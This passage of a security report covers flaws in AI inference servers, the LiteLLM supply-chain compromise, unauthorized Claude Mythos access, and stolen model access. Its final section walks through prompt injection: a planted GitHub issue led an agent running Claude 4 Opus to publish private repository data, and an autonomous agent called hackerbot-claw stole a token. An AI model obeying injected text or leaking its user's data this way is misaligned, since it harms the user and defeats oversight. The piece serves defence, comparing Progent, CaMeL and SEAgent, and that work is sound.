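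SGLang's developers had by then begun to replace pickle with msgpack. Operators already had a setting to turn pickle off for internal messages, but in July 2026 pickle was still on by default. SGLang has since reached version 1.0, and its current list of settings, *Environment Variables*, doesn't include that one, so it is unclear whether the default has changed.

### A video that overflowed the decoder

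Some models accept video as input. A user sends vLLM a link, and the server downloads the file and decodes it into pictures before passing them to the model. Video and image formats are complicated, and programmers usually write decoders in C or C++ for speed. These languages do not stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has reserved, an error called an overflow. An attacker who controls what is written there can sometimes take over the program.

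vLLM decodes video with OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. According to OX Security, OpenCV includes its own copy of another program, FFmpeg, whose decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format had such an overflow. An operator who updated FFmpeg on the machine would therefore not have fixed the copy that vLLM was using.

The overflow alone would seldom have been enough to run an attacker's code, because operating systems place a program's data at random positions in memory and an attacker doesn't know where that data is. But vLLM had a second flaw. It replied to invalid images with an error message that contained a memory address. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) estimates that this cut the number of positions an attacker would have to try from four billion to about eight.

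Together, the two flaws, published on 2 February 2026, allowed remote code execution on vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the repair in 0.14.1. The attacker had to be able to reach a server that was running a video model. vLLM requires no login by default, but according to the project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attack is possible even if the operator has set an API key. The standard remedy for open servers would therefore not have been enough. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker needs neither a login nor any action by a user and gains full control of the system.

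Part of the repair removed memory addresses from error messages. That makes any future overflow harder to exploit, but the decoder still needs its own fix. MITRE's record showed no known exploitation on 3 February, and Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it described the flaw.

### A template inside a model file

A model file often includes a chat template along with the weights. The template arranges a conversation in the layout that the model saw in training. Developers write these templates in Jinja2, a template language for Python that can evaluate expressions as well as insert text. Unless the program that fills in the template restricts it, an expression can start from harmless objects and reach Python functions that run commands.

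SGLang did not restrict templates in its reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance to a query. CERT/CC published the flaw as CVE-2026-5760 on 20 April 2026. An attacker could exploit it by publishing a model with a malicious template and waiting for an operator to load the model. A reranking request would then run the attacker's code with SGLang's permissions. Checking users' requests would not have prevented this, because the request itself could be harmless.

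Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The attack works only if an operator installs a particular model, but the score still seems justified because people routinely download models from strangers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The malicious file would be in GGUF, a format that does not store weights as pickles, so a team that had given up pickled weights for safety could reasonably have thought it harmless.

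The problem was well known by then. The Hacker News (2026) recounts that researchers had found the same class of flaw in the llama-cpp-python package in 2024, and that vLLM's developers had fixed one in late 2025. Template injection also played a part in the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

CERT/CC published without a reply from SGLang's maintainers or a patch to offer. According to Wiz, the maintainers merged a fix nine days later, on 29 April, and it is included in version 0.5.11. SGLang now fills in reranking templates in Jinja2's restricted mode, as CERT/CC had recommended.

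Weight files can also still contain code. One of the six flaws from July, CVE-2026-15976, is in the function that replaces a running model's weights with new ones from disk. If the new weights are in an older file format, SGLang can fall back to loading them as pickles. An operator who checks only the chat template would miss code in the weights.

### An image link that led inside the network

LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can serve models that interpret images. A request can link to an image instead of including it, and the server then fetches the image. Before version 0.12.3, LMDeploy fetched any web address it received, including internal addresses that the sender could not reach directly. This server-side request forgery flaw is CVE-2026-33626.

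Igor Stepansky of Orca Security discovered the LMDeploy flaw in February 2026. According to the project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-6W67-HWM5-92MQ* (2026), LMDeploy also listened on all network interfaces and required no API key by default. An attacker needed only an internet-facing server with a vision model loaded.

The advisory states that an attacker would receive cloud credentials from the metadata service, but its test shows only that the server contacted an address the researcher chose. The "stolen" key in the test was a label he had put in the link. LMDeploy treats what it fetches as an image, so it is not obvious how the text of a credential would get back to the attacker. An attacker could certainly map the internal network, because the server's errors differ depending on whether a program answers at the address.

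The first fix was also incomplete. It rejected links to internal addresses, but a web server can answer a request with a redirect, which sends the visitor to another address. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Server-Side Request Forgery via HTTP Redirect Bypass* explains that LMDeploy checked only the original link and then followed redirects without checking them. An attacker could therefore submit a link to a public site that redirected the server to an internal address. This second flaw, which OSV's *CVE-2026-63764* (2026) dates to 21 July, affected versions up to 0.14.0. The developers have since fixed it.

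The code that the original advisory recommended also has a flaw in how it checks addresses. It checks a name's address, but the server looks up the name again when it connects. Ghosh's proxy for agent sandboxes avoids this weakness.

### From advisory to first attack in 12.5 hours

The LMDeploy flaw became well known because of how quickly someone tried to exploit it. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports a first attempt 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw was published. Sysdig, which sells attack-detection software, recorded the attempt on a honeypot running a vulnerable version of LMDeploy.

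The result depends on which publication starts the clock. Sysdig lists three, all in April 2026 and in universal time, and the attempt came at 03:35 on 22 April:

| Publication | Time | Delay until the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on LMDeploy's own GitHub page | 18 April, 15:09 | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| Entry in the US National Vulnerability Database | 20 April, 21:16 | 30 hours 19 minutes |
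| Advisory in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig started from the last of these because advisories on individual projects' pages are hard to search. That is reasonable for measuring how long a typical operator had to react, but it is a poor measure of how fast attackers work, since anyone watching LMDeploy's page had three more days.

Sysdig set up the honeypot only after the advisory appeared in the main database, so it could not have recorded an earlier attack. Attackers may have targeted other servers before 22 April. The 12.5 hours are therefore an upper limit on the time to the first attack anywhere, not an average.

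The observation consists of ten requests from one address over eight minutes. The visitor tried the cloud metadata service, then the usual port of one database program, then a public testing service that would show whether the server could reach the internet. Next they tried a function specific to LMDeploy that disconnects one machine from another, so this was probably not a routine internet-wide scan. They finished with three more internal ports, including the usual one of a second database program. Sysdig calls the visitor an attacker, but a curious researcher might have sent similar requests. The address was in Hong Kong and could have been rented.

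The attacker could have copied the first request to the honeypot from the advisory, which contained a complete sample request with the same model name and target address. Sysdig points out that no exploit code was available in the usual places, and suggests that language models now help people turn advisories into working attacks within hours. That may be true in general, but this attack didn't require a language model.

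LMDeploy had 7,798 stars on GitHub, which Sysdig puts at about a tenth of the figure for vLLM or Ollama, yet somebody attacked it within a day. Operators of little-known software therefore can't count on attackers overlooking it, and a monthly update schedule is too slow. Attackers took a similar time, roughly 20 hours, to exploit Langflow's second flaw, but both figures come from Sysdig, which chooses which cases to publish and benefits from urgency. To estimate the typical delay between an advisory and an attack, researchers would need to follow a large set of advisories, including those for flaws that nobody ever exploited.

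### Controls for each way in

Some ShadowMQ repairs switched to a safe message format and others restricted who could send messages. A server with several machines needs both. A message in a safe format such as JSON or msgpack cannot make the receiver call a function, so an attacker can send only misleading data. That data can still do a lot of harm if the server accepts it from strangers. By default, affected versions of LMDeploy let anyone who could reach the server order it to drop its connection to another machine. One of SGLang's July flaws, CVE-2026-15978, let a stranger make the server send out all of a model's weights if the operator had not set an API key.

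NVIDIA's fix authenticates the sender of each internal message. The message includes a short code that only a holder of a shared secret key can compute, and the receiver checks the code before processing the message. This keeps out strangers who find the port. But if the messages are still pickles, an intruder who takes over one worker gets the key and can then run commands on the others. Operators can also make these ports listen only on a private network interface, if the software applies that setting.

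The video flaw could be contained by decoding video in a separate process with almost no permissions. The decoder would run in its own sandbox, without credentials or network access, and return plain pixels to the main server. An attacker who exploited an overflow could then do little except return bad images. Copying every frame between processes would slow the server, especially for long videos. The limits on permissions matter more than the separation, because SGLang can already encode images on separate machines, and the port that this feature opened was one of those that accepted pickles from anyone.

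Jinja2's restricted mode directly addresses malicious templates by limiting what an expression can access. However, it runs inside the server's own process, so a gap in it exposes everything the process can use. Such gaps do occur in similar software, and another of SGLang's July flaws was a sandbox escape in an optional feature. Operators can also read a template before they load a model, since templates are fairly short.

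LMDeploy's incomplete repair suggests that blocking internal addresses works best outside the inference server. Sysdig recommends egress rules that let the server contact only its model storage and logging system. Such rules would also stop attacks that use redirects or hostnames whose addresses change, but they would prevent the server from fetching users' images from the web. An operator who needs that feature could have a separate program fetch the images, or require users to upload them. Operators who cannot update can put a proxy in front of the server to remove image links from requests.

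The newer version of Amazon's cloud metadata service offers more specific protection for credentials by requiring a program to get a session token first. Getting the token takes a different type of web request, which LMDeploy's simple fetch could not make. Sysdig considers requiring this version the most cost-effective defence against flaws of this kind. SGLang servers need the same protection, because CERT/CC described a similar image-link flaw in SGLang in July 2026 that could also let attackers read files on the server.

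How much an intruder gains depends on what else the server is allowed to do. An inference server needs few credentials, but Sysdig finds that machines with GPUs typically have broad cloud permissions, which cover stored models and training data and often extend to other accounts. If the server can only read its own weights and write to a log, an intruder can still copy the model, read the prompts in memory and use the GPUs, but would have to find another flaw to reach the company's databases.

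## The LiteLLM compromise and the theft of model access

A gateway needs many more credentials than an inference server because it uses other companies' models on its owner's behalf. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway from BerriAI. In March 2026, criminals published two versions that stole passwords and keys from the machines where people installed them. A month later, outsiders were reported to be using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public, and some news reports blamed the LiteLLM theft.

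### One process with many keys

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers each have their own request format, API keys and billing. A company that uses several of them could write separate code for each and put the keys in every application, or it could use LiteLLM, which offers a single format for more than 100 models. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, LiteLLM has nearly 95 million downloads a month. It comes as a library that developers build into their own programs and as a standalone gateway for a whole company.

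When a request arrives, the gateway translates it into the provider's format, attaches the provider's key and sends it on. If one provider is down, the gateway can try another, so it needs the keys for both. It can encrypt the stored keys, but the running program has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls that program can decrypt them too.

The gateway gives each person or application a virtual key that works only at the gateway, so employees never need to see the provider keys. An administrator can cap spending on each virtual key, limit which models it can reach, and cancel it without disturbing anyone else. This is much safer than copying one OpenAI key into twenty applications.

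### How the attackers could publish

Anyone who holds a project's upload credential can publish a new version of its package on PyPI. The attackers got LiteLLM's credential through Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that LiteLLM used to check its own software.

*LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the threat intelligence vendor SOCRadar, traces the theft to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and took a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some of the stolen access still worked. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to put malicious code into Trivy.

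*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three weaknesses that let the malicious scanner reach the company's credentials. The build system installed the scanner, Trivy, without pinning its version. It ran every step, from testing to publishing, in one shared environment. That environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and two other services, so the scanner could read them even though it only needed to read code.

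LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers then apparently bypassed the build system and uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. LiteLLM suspects that a maintainer's account was compromised, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) refers to an exposed API token. Both could be true, since a maintainer's token gives access to the maintainer's projects. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the compromise.

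### What the two releases collected

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March with the malicious code in one of the gateway's own files. The code ran only if a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nothing on the machine was using LiteLLM.

The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, and the keys that people use to log in to other machines. It also copied environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program, which often include developers' OpenAI and Anthropic API keys. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If the upload failed, according to SOCRadar, the code created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. On Kubernetes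 it tried to start a container with full privileges on every machine in the cluster, and it left behind a program that checked for further instructions.

A mistake in the attackers' code exposed the compromise. The start-up file in the second release kept launching copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose staff traced the crash to LiteLLM. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* gives the time of discovery as 11:48. The attackers then flooded the public report on GitHub with spam and used a maintainer's account to close it.

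### How long the releases were available, and who installed them

LiteLLM says PyPI blocked the two versions after about 40 minutes, but PyPI says it took 2 hours and 32 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, the technology body of England's health service, puts the block at 13:38, as does Integrity360. That time would mean the versions were available for almost three hours.

LiteLLM's 40-minute estimate is almost certainly too short. PyPI received its first report of the malware 79 minutes after the upload. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, while LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, there would have been only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if everyone had fetched the newest version. Many later accounts, including SOCRadar's, repeat the shorter time. LiteLLM was more cautious in its advice than in its estimate, and told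 users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00.

The attack had fewer victims than the 119,000 downloads suggest, because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly. People were at risk if they installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or installed another program that did so for them. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations work this way. LiteLLM's hosted service was safe. Its official Docker image, a ready-made container, was also safe because it specifies exact versions of everything in it, so companies that ran the central gateway from this image were not affected. The malware probably reached mostly developers' computers and build systems, which tend to hold fewer model keys than a gateway but more credentials of other kinds.

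SOCRadar's analysis points mainly to Trivy, although its title blames the LiteLLM breach for exposing more than 2,500 companies. Of the 2,188 organizations in the detailed records, 95% appeared before the malicious LiteLLM versions came out on 24 March, and only about a hundred first appeared on or after that date. The records consist of files captured from build systems, so they could easily omit laptops and ordinary servers that LiteLLM infected. They include OpenAI keys from 157 organizations, and a broker has offered data from the campaign for sale on Telegram. SOCRadar cautions that an organization's presence in the records does not show that anyone used its credentials.

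### The repairs, and another flaw a month later

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, hired Google's security company Mandiant to investigate, and paused new releases until 30 March. Dholakia and Jaff of LiteLLM say its new build system runs tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner would no longer find the publishing credentials. LiteLLM also began moving to PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which issues a short-lived token for each release instead of a permanent one. Another company, Veria Labs, checked the 20 previous versions and found no sign of tampering.

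The same post states that, on the evidence so far, nobody could attack the gateway without logging in. In April LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw that allowed this. Unlike the malicious releases, the flaw was in the central gateway itself. To check a caller's key, the gateway inserted it into the text of a database query, so a specially written "key" could change the query. This mistake, called SQL injection, has been familiar to programmers for decades. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) reproduces CISA's entry, which says an attacker could read the gateway's database and gain access to the credentials it manages. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

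### Unauthorized users of Claude Mythos

Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. In April 2026 it gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and Cisco, so they could fix their software first. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced this plan. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters had seen.

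Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through the systems of one of its outside vendors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, it had detected no breach beyond the vendor's systems and no compromise of its own.

The technology site Slashdot reprinted Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member already had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them for another company. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew that format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies. The group reportedly had access to other unreleased Anthropic models too. To avoid attention, its members asked Mythos for harmless things such as simple websites. Two days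 after Bloomberg's story, Fortune (2026) wrote that the group still had access.

Mercor was the first organization to acknowledge publicly that TeamPCP's campaign had harmed it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), and it called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. It was unclear how the gang had obtained the data, and Mercor did not answer questions about it, according to Fortune's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), and a class action covering more than 40,000 people followed.

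The evidence for a connection between LiteLLM and Mythos varies from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The malicious LiteLLM releases affected Mercor | Mercor confirms it |
| Lapsus$ got Mercor's data by way of those releases | Plausible, but unconfirmed |
| The Mercor breach revealed how Anthropic formats its models' addresses | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| The group used this format to find Mythos | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
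| A member's existing permission let the group use Mythos | Bloomberg's unnamed source. The permission came from contract work, not from LiteLLM |

Even if every step is true, the LiteLLM breach contributed only a clue to the address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* overstates this link by saying that the LiteLLM breach caused the Mercor breach, which then caused the one at Anthropic. It also traces the LiteLLM breach to a company that allegedly supplied fake security credentials, which does not match LiteLLM's account of the stolen publishing credentials.

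A model's security should not depend on keeping its address secret. If Bloomberg's source is right, the more serious failure was that a contractor's permission to evaluate some Anthropic models also gave access to one the contractor was not supposed to use.

### The trade in stolen model access

Mythos was unusual because few people were allowed to use it. Thieves more often want access to ordinary models that somebody else pays for. Sysdig named the theft of such access LLMjacking in May 2024, after it watched attackers take cloud credentials from a server with outdated web software and use them to reach Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud.

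Thieves find keys in public code repositories, in configuration files left open to the internet, and in data collected by malware like that hidden in LiteLLM. Most of these keys no longer work or have little value, so the thieves test them automatically. The attackers Sysdig watched had a program that could check credentials for ten AI services. It sent deliberately faulty requests, which cost nothing and return an error message that shows whether the account may use a model. The attackers also checked whether the account's owner was recording prompts.

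Resellers then put the working keys behind their own gateway. A customer pays for a password to the gateway, which attaches a stolen key to each request, much as LiteLLM attaches a legitimate one. If the owner cancels a key, the gateway can switch to another. The customer never sees the keys and may not know whose account is billed. Other resellers don't need stolen keys because they use Ollama servers that have no login.

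Sysdig calculated in 2024 that an attacker could run up a bill of more than $46,000 a day by using one victim's account to its limits in every region. This figure is a worst case based on Amazon's quotas and prices, not an actual bill.

Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how the trade is organized. In July 2024 the company noticed that people were using its customers' keys to generate images that broke its rules. It sued in federal court in Virginia that December, and in February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to Microsoft, some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and the buyers made harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The tools were designed to get around the image service's safeguards as well as its billing.

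The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website important to the operation. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group, and that some members then began to blame one another in messages to the company's lawyers. Microsoft did not say in its announcements how much the abuse had cost customers. Most of this account comes from Microsoft, whose service had accepted the stolen keys.

### Which defences would have helped

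Specifying exact package versions protects against malicious new releases, as it did for LiteLLM's official image. But a version number is not always enough. When TeamPCP took over Trivy, it redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on one component to malicious code, so a build system requesting an old, trusted version could still have received the malicious code. PyPI therefore recommends lock files, which record a cryptographic fingerprint of each package. If a package's contents change, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation fails.

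Developers can also wait before installing new releases. PyPI suggests three days, which would have been long enough to avoid the LiteLLM malware. But FutureSearch found that malware only because it crashed a computer, and better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. Waiting is also dangerous when the new release fixes a vulnerability. Attackers exploited LiteLLM's SQL injection vulnerability within 36 hours, so an operator who waited three days to install the fix could have lost every key in the gateway. PyPI advises exempting security updates from the delay, and two common update tools already do so.

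TeamPCP's collection was on sale months after the theft, and by then any short-lived keys in it would have expired. But many model providers issue API keys that work until someone cancels them. A company can at least give its developers virtual keys and keep the provider keys in the gateway. Malware on a developer's laptop would then find only a gateway key, subject to that developer's limits. If the gateway were on a private network, the thieves couldn't use the key from outside. Virtual keys do not help if an intruder takes over the gateway.

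Spending limits are the most direct protection against a bill like the one Sysdig calculated. The company needs to set them at the provider as well as at the gateway, because a thief who has the provider's key can send requests straight to the provider and bypass the gateway's budgets. If the limit is strict, a thief who uses up the budget also cuts off the company's legitimate work. A spending limit would have done little in the Mythos case, because a few people building simple websites do not use much computing power.

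Keeping a separate log for each key helps an operator see which one is being used unusually and cancel only that one. These logs work best against resellers, whose many customers produce a sudden rise in traffic at all hours. The Mythos group was harder to spot because it was reportedly trying to look unremarkable and had a contractor's valid permission. A log could still have exposed it if somebody had compared the models each contractor used with the models each was supposed to evaluate. It would have been better for the server to check every request against a list of people approved to use Mythos, because it would then have refused anyone else, even if they had guessed the model's address.

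A provider can also accept a key only from an approved network or device. This would have made most of the keys in the Storm-2139 case useless to resellers. It would have been less effective against the LiteLLM malware, which left a program on infected machines that could have let the attackers send requests from an approved address. In the Mythos case, it would have kept out forum members on their own computers, but not the contractor or anyone whose requests the contractor was willing to pass on.

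## Tool connectors that let a prompt misuse an agent's permissions

An agent already has its user's permissions and may follow instructions in the text it reads. An attacker who can supply that text may therefore not need to steal anything, whereas the thieves in the LiteLLM case had to steal keys before they could use anyone's accounts. Researchers showed this in May 2025 with a bug report on GitHub that led an agent to publish private information.

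### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub offers an official tool server that connects agents to GitHub through MCP. Agents can use it to read issues (bug reports and requests), open files, and submit pull requests (proposed code changes). According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the tool server works through the user's account, so the agent can reach private repositories as well as public ones. Any stranger can file an issue on a public repository.

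Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that starts with an issue planted in a public GitHub repository. The company, which sells security tools for agents, used a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories. In the issue, the attacker praised the game, complained that its author wasn't better known, and asked for a section about the author based on the author's other projects. A researcher playing the user then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request on the public one, where anyone could read the names of private projects, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

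In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the programmer Simon Willison calls the combination behind this attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Each is harmless alone, but the GitHub tool server supplies all three.

Claude Desktop asks its user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs reports that many people choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. It published the agent's complete record of the session, which leaves little doubt that the attack worked. But its researchers attacked only their own account and gave no success rate over repeated attempts.

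### Why every call was authorized

The agent made three kinds of call, and GitHub had a good reason to accept each one:

| Call | Why GitHub accepted it |
|---|---|
| List the issues in the public repository | The user asked for this, and anyone may read them |
| Read files in the private repositories | The user's account owns them |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | The user's account may write there |

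As with the developer's broad GitHub token in the first section, a sandbox or network limits would not have helped, because the agent used valid access and contacted only GitHub.

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with many permissions, the deputy, uses them on behalf of someone who has fewer. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the phone's location gets it through the settings app, which has that permission. On GitHub, the stranger could write an issue but could not read the private repositories, while the agent could do both. GitHub checked whether the user's account was allowed to read the files, but it could not determine whose words had prompted the request.

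In an ordinary program, a developer can often fix a confused deputy by passing along the requester's identity and checking that person's permissions. This is harder with an agent, because the user's request and the stranger's issue reach the model as one stream of text. Nobody has found a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and treat the rest only as information.

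When agents can give each other work, an attacker can use one agent to misuse another's permissions. In one demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source on a system that already has an agent for the door locks. The search agent has no tool for opening doors, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the lock agent to open them, and the lock agent complies. Text on a web page can also trick a legitimate search agent into making the same request.

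### Faulty code in an MCP server

Invariant Labs calls its finding a critical vulnerability, but says that GitHub's server code is not at fault and that GitHub cannot fix the problem with a patch. MCP software also has ordinary programming errors, which need a different response.

In January 2026 the security company Cyata described three flaws in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's tool server for working with Git repositories on a user's own machine. An operator can restrict the server to one repository at startup, but versions affected by one of the flaws, CVE-2025-68145, did not check later calls against that restriction. An agent following injected instructions could make the server work on any other repository that the server's process could reach. Anthropic fixed this in version 2025.12.18, which checks the repository path in each call.

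In that case, the operator had set the right limit but the code failed to apply it, so an update solved the problem. An update would not have helped in the GitHub demonstration, because the user had set no such limit. An attacker may also tamper with the tools themselves, which researchers call tool poisoning. The remedy for that is to remove the bad tool server.

A GitHub token limited to the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak. But a user who works on ten repositories would have to switch tokens between tasks, and most people will probably prefer one that works everywhere. Researchers have therefore tried to leave the broad credential in place and either fit the agent's permissions to each task or track the information it uses.

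### Permission rules for each tool

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The checkpoint compares each tool call with a list of rules, without using a language model. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, usually under conditions on the values the agent passes to it. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is the user. Progent applies the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that no rule covers. After a blocked call, the agent receives an error message and can carry on with the rest of its task.

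A fixed set of rules would suit few tasks, so a language model writes a policy for each request and revises it as the work proceeds. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools.

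A solver, a program that settles logical questions by exact calculation, then compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy permits any call that the old one did not, it is an expansion and needs approval. A policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once. In this case, the solver finds an expansion. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts messages to that name, which needs no approval.

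One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so Progent blocks the call. The injected text might also fool the model that writes the policies, but the solver would then report any expansion of the agent's permissions, which would take effect only if the user or an automatic rule approved it.

In the GitHub case, the request to look at the open issues in one repository would probably produce a policy that allows reading those issues and little else. Reading a private repository would require expanding the policy, so the user would see an unexpected request for approval. The private data would be safe as long as the user refused.

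Progent can run as a proxy between a finished product and its MCP servers, without changes to the product. As a proxy, it cannot check the product's built-in tools, because their calls don't pass through it.

### Keeping outside data from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, plans an agent's actions before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

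A planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there. A special interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from the email's text, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. An instruction hidden in the email may change the second model's answer but cannot add a step to the program.

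It could still make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The interpreter therefore tags every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension of the design, the tags record where a value came from and who may read it. Bob's address inherits the email's tags because it was extracted from there. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call. A policy for sending email might accept only addresses the user already trusts, and ask the user about any others.

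A smart-home test by Ji and colleagues shows that CaMeL's plan and policies protect against different attacks. A homeowner asks an agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the identity number in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker has added text with another number to the message, and the agent gives the attacker access. A policy that rejected numbers from messages would prevent this, but it would also reject the daughter's real number, so somebody would have to confirm it.

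For the GitHub request, the planning model would write a program that lists the issues and summarizes them. The program would contain no step that opens a private repository, and the planted issue could not add one. CaMeL would have much more trouble with a request to carry out whatever instructions the issues contain, because the planning model cannot plan the steps before anyone has read the issues.

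CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept this text away from their planning models. The coordinator then included the summary in its written request to the third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated the entire request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email.

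The fix sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any request from one agent to another if the request's instruction text depends on something a tool returned. The data keeps its tags, so the receiving agent can still apply policies to it.

### Mandatory access control over agents and tools

Under mandatory access control, a system's operator sets rules that its programs cannot change. Ji and colleagues modelled SEAgent, a similar system for agents, partly on SELinux, a well-known version for Linux.

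In SEAgent, each tool has five labels: what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are private. Agents are labeled for trustworthiness, and document databases for trustworthiness and privacy. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has gone, for example from a text message to the agent that read it and then to a second agent that changes phone settings. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its policies. Each policy specifies a path through the graph, conditions on the labels along it, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

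One policy in the tests denies a call if unverified outside information could have led to it and the tool writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. The policy applies no matter how many agents are on the path from the information to the call. A separate policy for untrusted agents covers the lock example, because the path there runs from the unverified search agent through the lock agent to the door.

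On GitHub, the tool that reads public issues would presumably count as an unverified outside source, and opening a pull request as a moderately sensitive write. SEAgent would then let the agent read the private repositories but block the pull request that published their contents. It would also block a pull request that fixed a bug from a genuine report, and fixing such bugs is one of the main reasons to connect an agent to GitHub. An operator could allow these fixes by labeling issues as trustworthy, but the attack would then work again, because the label applies to the whole tool and cannot separate a colleague's issue from a stranger's.

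SEAgent allows any call that no policy matches, so a gap in its policies is likely to let an attack through. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so a gap in its rules is more likely to stop useful work. SEAgent's rules are also not fully mandatory, because a user who is asked about a call can permanently allow calls that match the same pattern.

SEAgent clears its graph after each user request because otherwise one web search would make every later action suspicious. If a new request depends on earlier work, a memory component restores the relevant entries and the record of where they came from.

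### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, which simulates an agent working with email, Slack, banking and travel bookings. It has 97 ordinary tasks, and its attacks plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. The designers of the three defences reported good results. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, ran Progent and CaMeL on the full set of tasks and found higher costs, although they were comparing them with their own system.

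| Defence and source | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Ordinary work done, without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9%, 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| Progent on AgentDojo (Ma and Schmid) | 31.5%, 3.8% | 70.1%, 60.8% of tasks |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo (Ma and Schmid) | 31.5%, 0% | 70.1%, 29.9% of tasks |
| CaMeL without data policies, on a version of AgentDojo with several agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9%, 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks, on another test |
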